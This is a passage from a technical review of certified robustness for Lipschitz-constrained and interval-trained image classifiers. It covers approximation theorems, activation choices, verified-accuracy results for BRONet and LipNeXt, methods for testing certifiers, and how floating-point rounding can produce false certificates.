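which are always 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. If x is a single number, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 · max(0, x) = −|x|. The slope is 1 when the ReLU is off and −1 when it is on, so the gradient keeps its full length. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, the same formula sorts a pair of values.

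Murari and colleagues prove two approximation theorems. The first covers networks that have an unrestricted linear layer before the residual layers and are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. The unrestricted layer can make many copies of the input. A matrix with n rows of length 1 can have norm √n, so the layerwise bound may be √n for a function whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. Developers usually limit this layer to norm 1, a case that Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the residual layers in current use are expressive enough, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

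In the second theorem, the weights are enough to prove the bound. The proof uses the fact that every piecewise-linear function is the maximum of several minima of linear functions. For d inputs, the network needs only d + 3 neurons per layer. It stores the input in d of them and computes the linear functions one at a time, so its depth grows with the number of functions. Two neurons compare each new value with the current minimum, and the last keeps the largest minimum so far. Extra linear maps between the residual layers load each new function, under weight limits similar to those of Tanielian and colleagues.

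| Architecture | Can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function | Weights prove the constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks whose true constant is at most 1 | Yes | No |
| ReLU layers, each with maximum norm at most 1 | No | Yes |
| MinMax layers with the limits of Tanielian and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| MinMax layers, each with Euclidean norm at most 1 | Left open by Anil and colleagues | Yes |
| Residual layers after an unrestricted first layer | Yes | No |
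| Residual layers after a first layer with norm at most 1 | Not covered by the theorems | Yes |
| Residual layers with extra linear maps | Yes | Yes |

The theorems behind this table don't limit the size of the network. González-Sanz and colleagues count the parameters that MinMax networks need under maximum-norm limits. For functions of q variables with α bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about 2^(q/α) times as many parameters. With ten variables, that is a factor of 1,024 for α = 1 and 32 for α = 2. A signed distance function usually has kinks, so the theorem gives it only the slower α = 1 rate. The Lipschitz bound proven in these results is also a fixed constant that may exceed 1, so the certificates can be loose.

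### More expressive activations have made little difference

Many certified image classifiers limit every layer's Euclidean norm to 1, which is one of the unsettled cases in the table. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) shows that MinMax networks of this kind cannot exactly compute a simple zigzag function N(x), which rises with slope 1 up to x = −1/2, falls with slope −1 until x = 1/2, and then rises with slope 1.

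MinMax is equivalent to taking the absolute value of some neurons, with rotations before and after. The first absolute value whose argument changes sign folds the line at some point x₀. That neuron then has the same value at x₀ − t and x₀ + t, so the hidden vectors for these two inputs are at most a fixed fraction of 2t apart. Later layers cannot increase this distance. But N rises by nearly 2t between the two inputs when t is large, so no such network can equal N.

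This failure depends partly on the choice of norm. Under the norm constraints used by Tanielian and colleagues, a MinMax network can compute N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1) exactly, with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof of the failure also requires arbitrarily large inputs. For bounded inputs, Prach and Lampert report only a small experiment, in which MinMax networks fitted N poorly between −3 and 3.

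One proposal is to use the zigzag itself as an activation and learn where it bends during training. Networks with this N-activation can represent every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. These networks can produce gentler slopes by splitting a signal x into 0.8x and 0.6x, applying the activation to the second part, multiplying the parts by 0.8 and 0.6 again, and adding them. Where the activation has slope −1, the result has slope 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

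The extra expressiveness hardly improved results on real images. Prach and Lampert compared the N-activation with MinMax on three datasets, using three types of linear layer. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the N-activation gave higher verified robust accuracy in seven of the nine settings, but five of those gains were 0.3 percentage points or less and the largest was 0.9. The activation's initial parameter values sometimes had a much larger effect. In one setting, starting every activation as the identity, instead of starting half of them as the absolute value, lowered the result from 60.7% to 51.2%.

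Other researchers learn the whole shape of a piecewise-linear activation, called a linear spline, during training. Prach and Lampert report that splines with three pieces are just as expressive for functions of one variable, but that they seem hard to train. One implementation needed three different learning rates and extra loss terms.

The simpler β-Abs activation of Hu and colleagues takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation that the neighbouring layers can absorb. At the same radius, their preferred setting of β = 0.75 beat MinMax by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. But β = 0.5 also beat MinMax, by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so about half of the gain does not come from expressiveness.

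### How many parameters does certification need?

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the size of networks that fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d input dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. If the inputs have length about 1 and are well spread out in all directions, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

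√(n · d / p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping the constant near 1 therefore takes about n · d parameters, and a network with a hundredth of that number has a constant of at least about 10.

This implies a bound for certification with two classes. If the Lipschitz check certifies every training input at radius ε with the correct label, we can rescale the score difference to have Lipschitz constant 1/ε and cap it at 1 and −1 to get a function that fits the labels exactly. By the theorem, p must then be at least about n · d · ε².

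At the radii in common use, this is a weak requirement. A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values are all 0.5 has length 28, so the usual radius of 0.141 shrinks to about 0.005 when we rescale the image to length 1. The minimum for 50,000 images then falls from about 150 million parameters to about 4,000. Real images may not meet the theorem's assumptions, and constant factors could change the figure considerably, but the theorem gives little reason to blame low verified robust accuracy on too few parameters. Prach and Lampert also doubt that the theorem applies to their networks, which are not meant to fit the training data perfectly.

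Leino argues that certification needs capacity beyond what Bubeck and Sellke count, because a network may have a robust boundary and a small Lipschitz constant but too small a margin at some robust inputs. The score max(x₁, x₂) near its corner is an example. The check already certifies training inputs that the network fits with labels 1 and −1 and Lipschitz constant 1/ε, so the extra capacity is needed only for the other robust inputs, where the level curves have to follow the distance to the boundary.

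Adding parameters helps little if the bound on K is loose. Huster and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on the layerwise bound. The certificates were far weaker than the separation of the data allows, on both training and new images, and larger networks improved them little. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and needed a better way to represent functions with a tight bound.

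### Would curved activations help?

Leino suggests avoiding the drawbacks of rounding corners by using activations that are smooth and preserve the gradient's length. Taken literally, these requirements rule out every nonlinear activation. An activation that acts on one neuron must have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, and a smooth function's slope can't jump between the two, so the activation is a straight line. Activations that turn k values into k new ones must also be linear, because the only smooth maps that preserve the length of every gradient are rigid motions.

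Leino's argument needs curved level sets, though, and not smoothness everywhere. A unit that outputs the Euclidean length √(u² + v²) of its two inputs has curved level sets, and its slope is 1 everywhere except at (0, 0). With one such unit, a network can compute

√(max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)²) − max(0, −max(x₁, x₂)),

which is the exact signed distance to the corner. At (3, 4) it equals 5, the true distance, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound can still be a problem, because a program that adds the constants of the two terms gets 2.

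The N-activation, linear splines and β-Abs are all piecewise linear, so experiments with them don't test Leino's idea. LipNeXt does contain a curved step near its output, which computes the Euclidean length of each channel's values across all image positions. Leino's impossibility theorem for piecewise-linear networks therefore doesn't apply to LipNeXt. But Hu and colleagues did not compare this step with a piecewise-linear alternative, so its effect on certification is unknown.

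Leino also points to randomized smoothing, which produces smooth boundaries and achieves higher certified accuracy than deterministic methods. That comparison doesn't isolate smoothness either, because randomized smoothing also changes the classifier and the kind of guarantee. None of these studies tests curvature on its own. One could test it directly by training the same network twice, once with Euclidean lengths and once with the largest absolute value, which is also 1-Lipschitz but piecewise linear.

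### A wider class contains new boundaries too

ReLU networks with added Euclidean-length units can exactly implement every two-class boundary that ReLU networks can express. Each class's region is a finite union of convex shapes with flat faces. The point in such a shape nearest to x is a piecewise-linear function of x, so the distance from x to the shape is the length of a vector that is piecewise linear in x. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the region. Subtracting the distance to class 1's region from the distance to class 2's region gives the signed distance to the boundary.

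However, the wider class also contains boundaries that ReLU networks cannot express, such as the ellipse √(x₁²/4 + x₂²) = 1. The obvious score, √(x₁²/4 + x₂²) − 1, has Lipschitz constant 1. At (4, 0) it guarantees a radius of 1, although the ellipse is 2 away. No other network in the class computes the exact distance either, because finding the nearest point on an ellipse means solving a quartic equation. The solution generally involves cube roots, and these networks can produce only square roots. The Lipschitz check is therefore still incomplete on the wider class if one implementation has to work at every radius.

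In binary classification, completeness at every radius requires the hypothesis class to contain the signed distance to each of its own decision boundaries, up to a constant factor. The class of all Lipschitz functions has this property. Under the maximum norm, the class of piecewise-linear functions has it too. Under the Euclidean norm, so does the class of Lipschitz functions defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, but this description doesn't tell a developer which activations to use.

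A developer may still prefer the wider class. When the class grows, every boundary that had an exact implementation keeps it, and many others gain one. But training may choose one of the new boundaries because it fits the data better, even if the certifier then rejects more of the robust inputs around it.

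## How close do trained networks come to exact certification?

At a small Euclidean radius, one well-documented image classifier has certificates for at least 90% of the test images on which it is both correct and robust. At three times that radius, this lower bound falls below two-thirds. Both bounds come from comparing verified robust accuracy with accuracy under attack. Further experiments would be needed to tell whether the certifier, the training or the architecture is responsible for any missing certificates.

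### How to bound the number of missed inputs

As noted earlier, verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies both correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that an input is not robust:

verified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The difference between the outer figures is the largest possible share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly but the certifier does not certify. This holds only if both figures are for the same network, test set, norm and radius.

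*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates BRONet-M, a network of 37 million parameters built mainly from orthogonal layers, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy without attacks is 81.1%. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, it classifies 76.1% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and a Lipschitz check certifies 69.9%. So at most 76.1 − 69.9 = 6.2% of the images are correctly classified and robust but lack a certificate.

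The 11.2-point difference between plain and verified accuracy includes 5.0 points of images for which AutoAttack found an adversarial example. No sound certifier can accept those images, so the full difference overstates how far the certifier is from exact. The table separates these images from the rest of the difference at three radii.

| Radius | Plain minus verified accuracy | Broken by the attack | Undecided |
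|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 25.8 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.7 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

The undecided images are either robust images that the check failed to certify or images on which a stronger attack would succeed. The share certified at 36/255 (69.9%) almost equals the share that survives the attack at 72/255 (69.7%). On CIFAR-100, the corresponding shares are 40.0% and 41.0%. We would expect roughly this if the check typically guaranteed half the distance at which the attack succeeds.

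Even a gap of zero would be weaker than exact certification, because it would cover only correctly classified test images, while Leino's definition covers every robust input.

The lower bound also depends on the certifier being sound. If accuracy under attack falls below verified accuracy, the certifier has a bug. Brau and colleagues describe such a bug in the original GloRo code. It certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius.

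### Current results in the Euclidean norm

LipNeXt, the convolution-free architecture that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has the highest verified accuracies at 36/255 in the table below. Many earlier networks recompute their orthogonal matrices from unrestricted parameters at every training step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a power series. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. This method makes it practical to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

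The main competing network is BRONet, shown in several sizes. "Generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Plain | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet-M | 37 million | None | 81.1% | 76.1% | 69.9% |
| | BRONet-L | 68 million | None | 81.6% | – | 70.6% |
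| | LipNeXt | 256 million | None | 85.0% | – | 73.2% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | – | 78.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | 4 million | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | BRONet-M | 37 million | None | 54.3% | 47.3% | 40.0% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | None | 57.4% | – | 44.1% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 1 million | 61.6% | – | 49.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | 1 million | 63.6% | – | 55.2% |
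| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3% | – | 37.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | – | 40.7% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

In 2023, Leino put the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at about 60%. Verified accuracy has since risen by more than 20 points, and generated images account for a good part of the rise. On ImageNet at 36/255, generated images brought BRONet's verified accuracy to within half a point of that of a LipNeXt model more than 20 times its size.

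The ranking changes at larger radii. At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reaches 45.9% certified accuracy, while one with 256 million reaches only 43.3%. AOL, a network from 2022, still leads both with 49.0%, although its plain accuracy is just 71.6%.

Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, so we cannot tell how much of LipNeXt's shortfall comes from images that an attack breaks and how much from images left undecided. They also train in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

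### Interval-based training under the maximum norm

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report some of the best current results for ReLU networks. Their method, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a loss that trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the original images.

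On CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, AD-CERT has a plain accuracy of 79%, an accuracy under attack of 68% and a verified accuracy of 65%. (The narrower network from the 2026 verification contest reached 66%.) At 8/255, the three figures are 53.7%, 36.7% and 35.8%. SortNet, the Lipschitz-based architecture that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, still has a higher verified accuracy at this radius, 40.4%.

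Melis and colleagues verified the trained networks with α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and is much slower than interval analysis. At 8/255, the gap between attacked and verified accuracy is under one point. This gap measures the share of inputs that α,β-CROWN left undecided, so it doesn't show that interval analysis is nearly exact.

These figures may also be too high for new images. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this area commonly tune training settings on the test set. When the team tuned on held-out training images instead, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 did worse. They also found that older methods nearly match newer ones at radius 8/255 when tuned well, and concluded that progress there has stalled.

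Figures for different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a maximum-norm perturbation of 2/255 can have a Euclidean length of √3072 · 2/255, or about 111/255. BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of images at 108/255, so it certifies at most 42.5% at 111/255. Lai and colleagues found that it classifies 68.8% correctly under a maximum-norm attack of size 2/255, about the same as AD-CERT. BRONet-L may be as robust as AD-CERT in the maximum norm, but at least 26% of images withstand the attack without being covered by its Euclidean certificate.

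### Testing the certifier

To test a certifier, we can run a tighter one on the same network. Any input that only the tighter one certifies is robust, so the first certifier failed to certify a robust input.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* that adding constraints to a convex relaxation never loses a certificate, provided the bounds on individual neurons stay the same. They also save computation by running slower certifiers only on the rival classes that faster ones could not rule out. On a small MNIST network, this cut verification time by up to 86% without lowering verified accuracy.

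*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al., 2025) compared certifiers on ReLU networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, using 200 test images for each network. The tightest certifiers used semidefinite programming, a convex relaxation that can capture how neurons vary together. The table gives accuracy under perturbations bounded in the Euclidean norm.

| Network | Radius | Lipschitz check | Tightest certifier | Under attack |
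|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 29% | 53% | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

For the fully connected network, 108 images survived the attack and the Lipschitz check certified 58 of them, leaving 50 undecided. The tightest certifier accepted 106, so at least 48 of those 50 were robust. It took about 18 minutes per image, which was too slow for the other networks. The faster SDP-CROWN certified some of the undecided images for those networks.

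The Lipschitz check in this experiment used the layerwise bound. On the fully connected network, a tighter upper bound on the Lipschitz constant certified only three more images. This suggests that most of the shortfall came from using one constant for the whole input space, although the tighter bound may still have been too high.

A slower certifier is not always tighter. On the large MNIST network, a branch-and-bound verifier spent about five minutes per image and certified none, because it computed its bounds over the box around the Euclidean ball instead of the ball itself.

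The test shows that the Lipschitz check is inexact on these networks, but not why. Training may have failed to find a better implementation of the same boundary, or the architecture may not allow one. As shown earlier, the layerwise bound can be exact at every radius for a ReLU network only if the network's boundary is flat.

These results may not carry over to BRONet or LipNeXt, whose orthogonal layers make the layerwise bound tighter. BRONet-M has a narrower gap, which suggests that orthogonal layers help, but it also differs in size and training from the networks behind these results.

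### Testing the learner

Comparing networks with the same architecture and verifier shows the effect of training. Melis and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in several ways for CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. CC-Dist, the method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a network to match a teacher network's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

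| Training | Plain | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (the teacher) | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CC-Dist | 81.0% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.2% |

The 0% is an estimate, based on the verifier certifying none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. CC-Dist did slightly better than AD-CERT under attack, but its undecided gap was about 10 points, compared with 3 for AD-CERT. Some of this may reflect tuning, since the original CC-Dist paper reports a verified accuracy of 64.6%.

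The result is clearer for MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the AD-CERT network scored 94.6% under attack and the teacher 93.8%. The verifier certified 94.0% of images for AD-CERT but again none of the first ten for the teacher. The architecture could therefore express a network that was about as robust as the teacher and much easier to certify, but adversarial training did not find it.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT had a gap of less than one point, but its plain accuracy was 20 points below the teacher's and its accuracy under attack was 5 points below. The gap doesn't include any accuracy lost because training moved the boundary to make certification easier.

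Adding training data can also show that a shortfall comes from learning. At a radius of 108/255, adding generated images raised the verified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 54.9%. The architecture and certifier were unchanged, so neither explains the lower figure. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of verified accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without extra data, plain accuracy rose but verified accuracy fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

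These results don't show whether the extra data made more test images robust or only made more of the robust ones certifiable. One could find out by comparing attacked and verified accuracy on the training and test images. If both are much lower on the test images, robustness has failed to generalise. If only verified accuracy is much lower, certifiability has probably failed to generalise.

Lai and colleagues plotted margins for training and test images. No training image had a margin above 2, even with a loss that rewards large margins, and they attribute this to the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks. But a small margin can mean either that the boundary is near or that the score rises slowly.

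The choice of loss also affects verified accuracy. Lai and colleagues propose a loss that gives less weight to images whose margin is already large. On a small network, it raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered plain accuracy by 0.6 points.

### Testing the architecture

Replacing one type of Lipschitz layer with another makes little difference. Lai and colleagues tried seven types in the same overall design, with the same loss and generated images. Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The type with the lowest result used so much memory that the network could have only two such layers instead of twelve. The more expressive N-activation also brought only small gains.

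Width has a larger effect. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, its verified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. But plain accuracy rose almost in proportion, from 40.5% to 51.7%, so between 56% and 58% of correct predictions had a certificate at every width tested.

In Leino's synthetic experiment, extra neurons helped the network round its level curves near a corner. If this were the main benefit of width in LipNeXt, we might expect the certified share to rise more clearly than it does. But a wider network also learns a different boundary, which may lie closer to some of the images. Without measurements of accuracy under attack, we cannot tell whether the wider networks certify a larger share of their robust inputs.

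An experiment by Lai and colleagues bears on Leino's suggestion that curved level sets would help. In an ImageNet network, they replaced a learned linear downsampling layer with one that computes the Euclidean length of each patch of values. Verified accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.1% at radius 36/255 and by only 0.1 points at the two larger radii. The gain may not come from curvature, because the change also made the step nonlinear.

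## What does completeness on a class guarantee to someone using a model?

Completeness on a class guarantees that each decision boundary in the class has some implementation on which the certifier is exact. The user's model may be a different implementation, and even if the certifier is exact on it, inputs too close to the boundary will correctly go uncertified. Completeness alone therefore guarantees nothing about any prediction the model makes. A user is protected only by a certificate for the specific input, which depends on the certifier being sound, whether or not it is complete.

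### A class, a model and an input

The Lipschitz check is complete on the class of all Lipschitz functions, but it can still fail to certify any input for a model in that class. For example, suppose the earlier clipped score equals x within 0.1 of 0 and is constant farther out. The check at radius 0.5 then rejects every input, even x = 100, which is 100 away from the boundary. The check is exact on the unclipped score x, which gives the same predictions, but that doesn't help someone using the clipped score.

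Interval analysis is incomplete on ReLU networks at every radius, as shown earlier, but when it certifies a particular image, that certificate is as much a proof as one from exact search.

A refusal doesn't show that an input is fragile. For the clipped score, a refusal gives no information because the check refuses everything, but on trained networks it gives some. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports running the Lipschitz check on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a fairly small network, at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. The check certified 46.1% of the images, and attacks found adversarial examples for another 33.4%, so at least 62% of the refused images were fragile. The remaining refused images, 20.5% of the test set, could be either robust or fragile.

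### Developers and auditors

Mangal and colleagues distinguish between using a certifier during training, on held-out data before deployment, and on each input after deployment. They argue that certification is mainly useful during training. A developer who controls training can look for an implementation of the decision boundary that suits the certifier, and completeness on the class means that one exists for whichever boundary training produces.

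An auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have that choice, but can either run a fast certifier and accept whatever it proves or run a slower, complete one. Mangal and colleagues cite results from the 2021 verification contest, in which leading tools needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

How hard a network is to audit also depends on how the supplier wrote it. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one whose properties are harder to verify. It takes ReLUs that are always on or always off for the allowed inputs and makes them unstable, which gives exact search more cases to consider. Its designers use it to create test problems for verifiers, but a supplier could presumably use it to obstruct an audit without changing the network's predictions.

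Auditors also have to trust the verifier. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once and an early prototype 955 times. Such errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem by training networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be unsound.

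### Accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues prove two theorems about what sound certificates guarantee in use. One concerns accuracy. Suppose an attacker can move every input by up to ε, in any way, including at random. The model's accuracy on the perturbed inputs is then at least its verified robust accuracy on the original ones. (The published statement has a strict inequality, but the proof allows equality.)

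Suppose the model classifies an input correctly and the certifier accepts it. Soundness means that the model predicts the same class at the perturbed input. If the true label is also the same there, the prediction is still correct. Every input that counts towards verified robust accuracy is therefore still classified correctly under attack.

The theorem assumes that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label never changes within ε of an input that can occur. The second assumption implies the first, by the earlier midpoint argument. Neither is necessary if we judge the model's prediction on a perturbed input by the label of the original input, which is often what a user cares about.

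The guarantee applies to the distribution of inputs, but developers measure verified robust accuracy on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the margin of error. With 10,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that the true figure is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. With 200 images, the margin is 8.7 points. This calculation fails if the developer tuned the model on the test images, or if the inputs in deployment come from a different source.

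### Answering only when the check passes

The other theorem concerns a system that runs the certifier on each incoming input and abstains if the check fails. Suppose the system answers at x, which an attacker may have produced by moving an original input by at most ε. The original is within ε of x, so the certificate at x covers it, and the model gives both the same class. This requires no assumption about the data, only that the certifier is sound and the attacker stays within the limit.

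The certifier must also be fast enough to run on every input. The Lipschitz check suits this because K is computed in advance. Murray's version, which also accounts for rounding errors, takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. An attacker may be able to provoke abstentions, so the lower bound on accuracy applies only to a model that always answers.

Mangal and colleagues express the result by saying that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that adversarial examples can also have certificates. The two statements are compatible because their assumptions about the attacker differ. Take the score x with ε = 0.5 and an original input of 0.3, which belongs to class 1. Every input with a certificate for class 2 lies at or below −0.5, at least 0.8 from the original. An attacker who can move the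 input by at most 0.5 cannot reach any of these inputs, but one without that limit can, and the wrong answer then comes with a valid certificate.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives only a minimum distance between an input and any other that the model would classify differently, not evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the input. They worry that users will read "certified" as "secure" and drop other precautions. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the wording is likely to create a false sense of security.

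### Must accuracy, robustness and fast certification conflict?

Mangal and colleagues argue that neither robustness nor reliance on a fast, incomplete certifier has to reduce accuracy, although many researchers believe that the first reduces it and the second reduces it further. They rely on Leino's result that, when the classes in the data are at least 2ε apart, a single function can be accurate, robust and easy to certify.

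Mangal and colleagues also respond to a 2019 proof by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple setting with Gaussian data. In that setting the classes overlap, so two inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close or identical. They doubt that this describes any task on which we would expect a robust classifier.

The argument proves only that the function exists, not that training can find it, as Mangal and colleagues concede. On Prach and Lampert's random-table dataset, for example, robust learning fails even though the classes are well separated. So the argument rules out a conflict in principle, but one may still arise when training on realistic amounts of data.

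Another objection is that real classes may overlap, as Zhang and Sun argue for CIFAR-10. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes the error due to uncertain labels from the extra error that robustness adds.

For example, suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with class 1 below 5 and class 2 above. A classifier can be 100% accurate, but no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius 0.5 on more than 90% of inputs, because one that separates the classes isn't robust within 0.5 of its decision boundary, a strip of width 1. If each label is also wrong with probability 10%, the limit falls to 81%.

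Even when the classes overlap, the fast Lipschitz check on the score x − 5 certifies every robust input, because Leino's theorem applies to any boundary and doesn't require separated data. The overlap creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not between robustness and certifiability.

### Changes outside the certified radius

All of these guarantees cover only changes up to a given size in a given norm. The usual Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255. A certificate at that radius doesn't cover changing every pixel value by one brightness step (1/255), because that change has a Euclidean length of about 55/255. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, in d dimensions, a Euclidean certificate of radius r guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√d.

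Moving an image slightly can produce an even much larger distance in this norm. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes one column of 32 pixels in all three colour channels. The Euclidean distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is roughly 70 times the certified radius, although a person would barely notice the shift.

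Mangal and colleagues accept that these norms don't capture everything people consider similar. They reply that nobody can write down a general definition of similarity for a certifier to use, and that using a second neural network to judge similarity would give attackers another network to fool. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement. Researchers have also extended the methods to some other changes, such as rotations, for which they certify a range of angles.

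### Rounding can invalidate a proof

Most soundness proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so a single operation can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million. Rounding can affect both the network's scores and the certifier's calculations.

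Murray tested the formally verified certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray published in 2025. It calculates in exact fractions, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. Murray looked for false certificates, where the certifier accepts an input but the float32 network classifies another input within the radius differently. Murray found 30 for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, Murray searched over ordinary images and found none.

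Murray then modified the networks to make rounding errors larger. In the MNIST network, this meant adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the combined effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and neither affects the Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's results barely change. But neighbouring float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, and summing such large numbers builds up large errors that remain after the offset is subtracted.

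The modification lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar modifications produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates there. The search can miss cases, so the true counts may be higher. An auditor therefore needs more than a sound proof in real arithmetic if the supplier of the weights may be hostile.

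### Do exact certificates leave less room for rounding?

For a nearby input x′ to refute a certificate at x, the rounding errors in the two margins must together exceed

(margin at x − εK) + (εK − actual fall in the margin from x to x′).

The first bracket is the amount by which x passed the check. The second is the amount by which εK overestimates the fall in exact arithmetic.

If the score is the distance to the boundary, the margin falls at the full rate K on the way to the nearest boundary point, so the conservatism in that direction vanishes as x′ approaches distance ε. An input that only just passes also has almost no slack, so a tiny rounding error can make its certificate false. If K is instead twice the steepest slope near x, an input that only just passes still has a margin of at least εK/2 everywhere within the radius. Nearly exact certificates therefore leave less room for rounding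 error, at least for inputs that only just pass.

Murray's analysis supports this reasoning. Earlier researchers had found false certificates from complete verifiers by looking for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary, but it was unclear whether the Lipschitz check was conservative enough to prevent them. The experiments show that it isn't always. But Murray did not compare nearly exact networks with looser ones, so this part of the inference remains untested.

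The size of the rounding errors probably matters more. The check appears to be quite loose on the CIFAR-10 network, yet the modified version of that network, which had the largest offset (4 million), also had the highest share of false certificates. In an ordinary float32 network, the errors are so small that exact certification should put only a very thin layer of inputs at risk of a false certificate.

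### Allowing for rounding errors

Using a larger K cannot solve the problem. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the network that actually runs has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the K of the exact network and certifies x only if

computed margin at x > εK + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The program computes both bounds layer by layer from the sizes of the weights and of the values passing through the network. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. Murray proved the method correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that implements it is not verified.

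The new check rejected all the false certificates from the earlier searches, and on the modified networks it certified nothing at the usual radii. The table shows how the check affects the verified robust accuracy of ordinary networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in the more precise float64 format and used measurements from that run to tighten the bounds. HIGGS is a dataset of simulated particle collisions.

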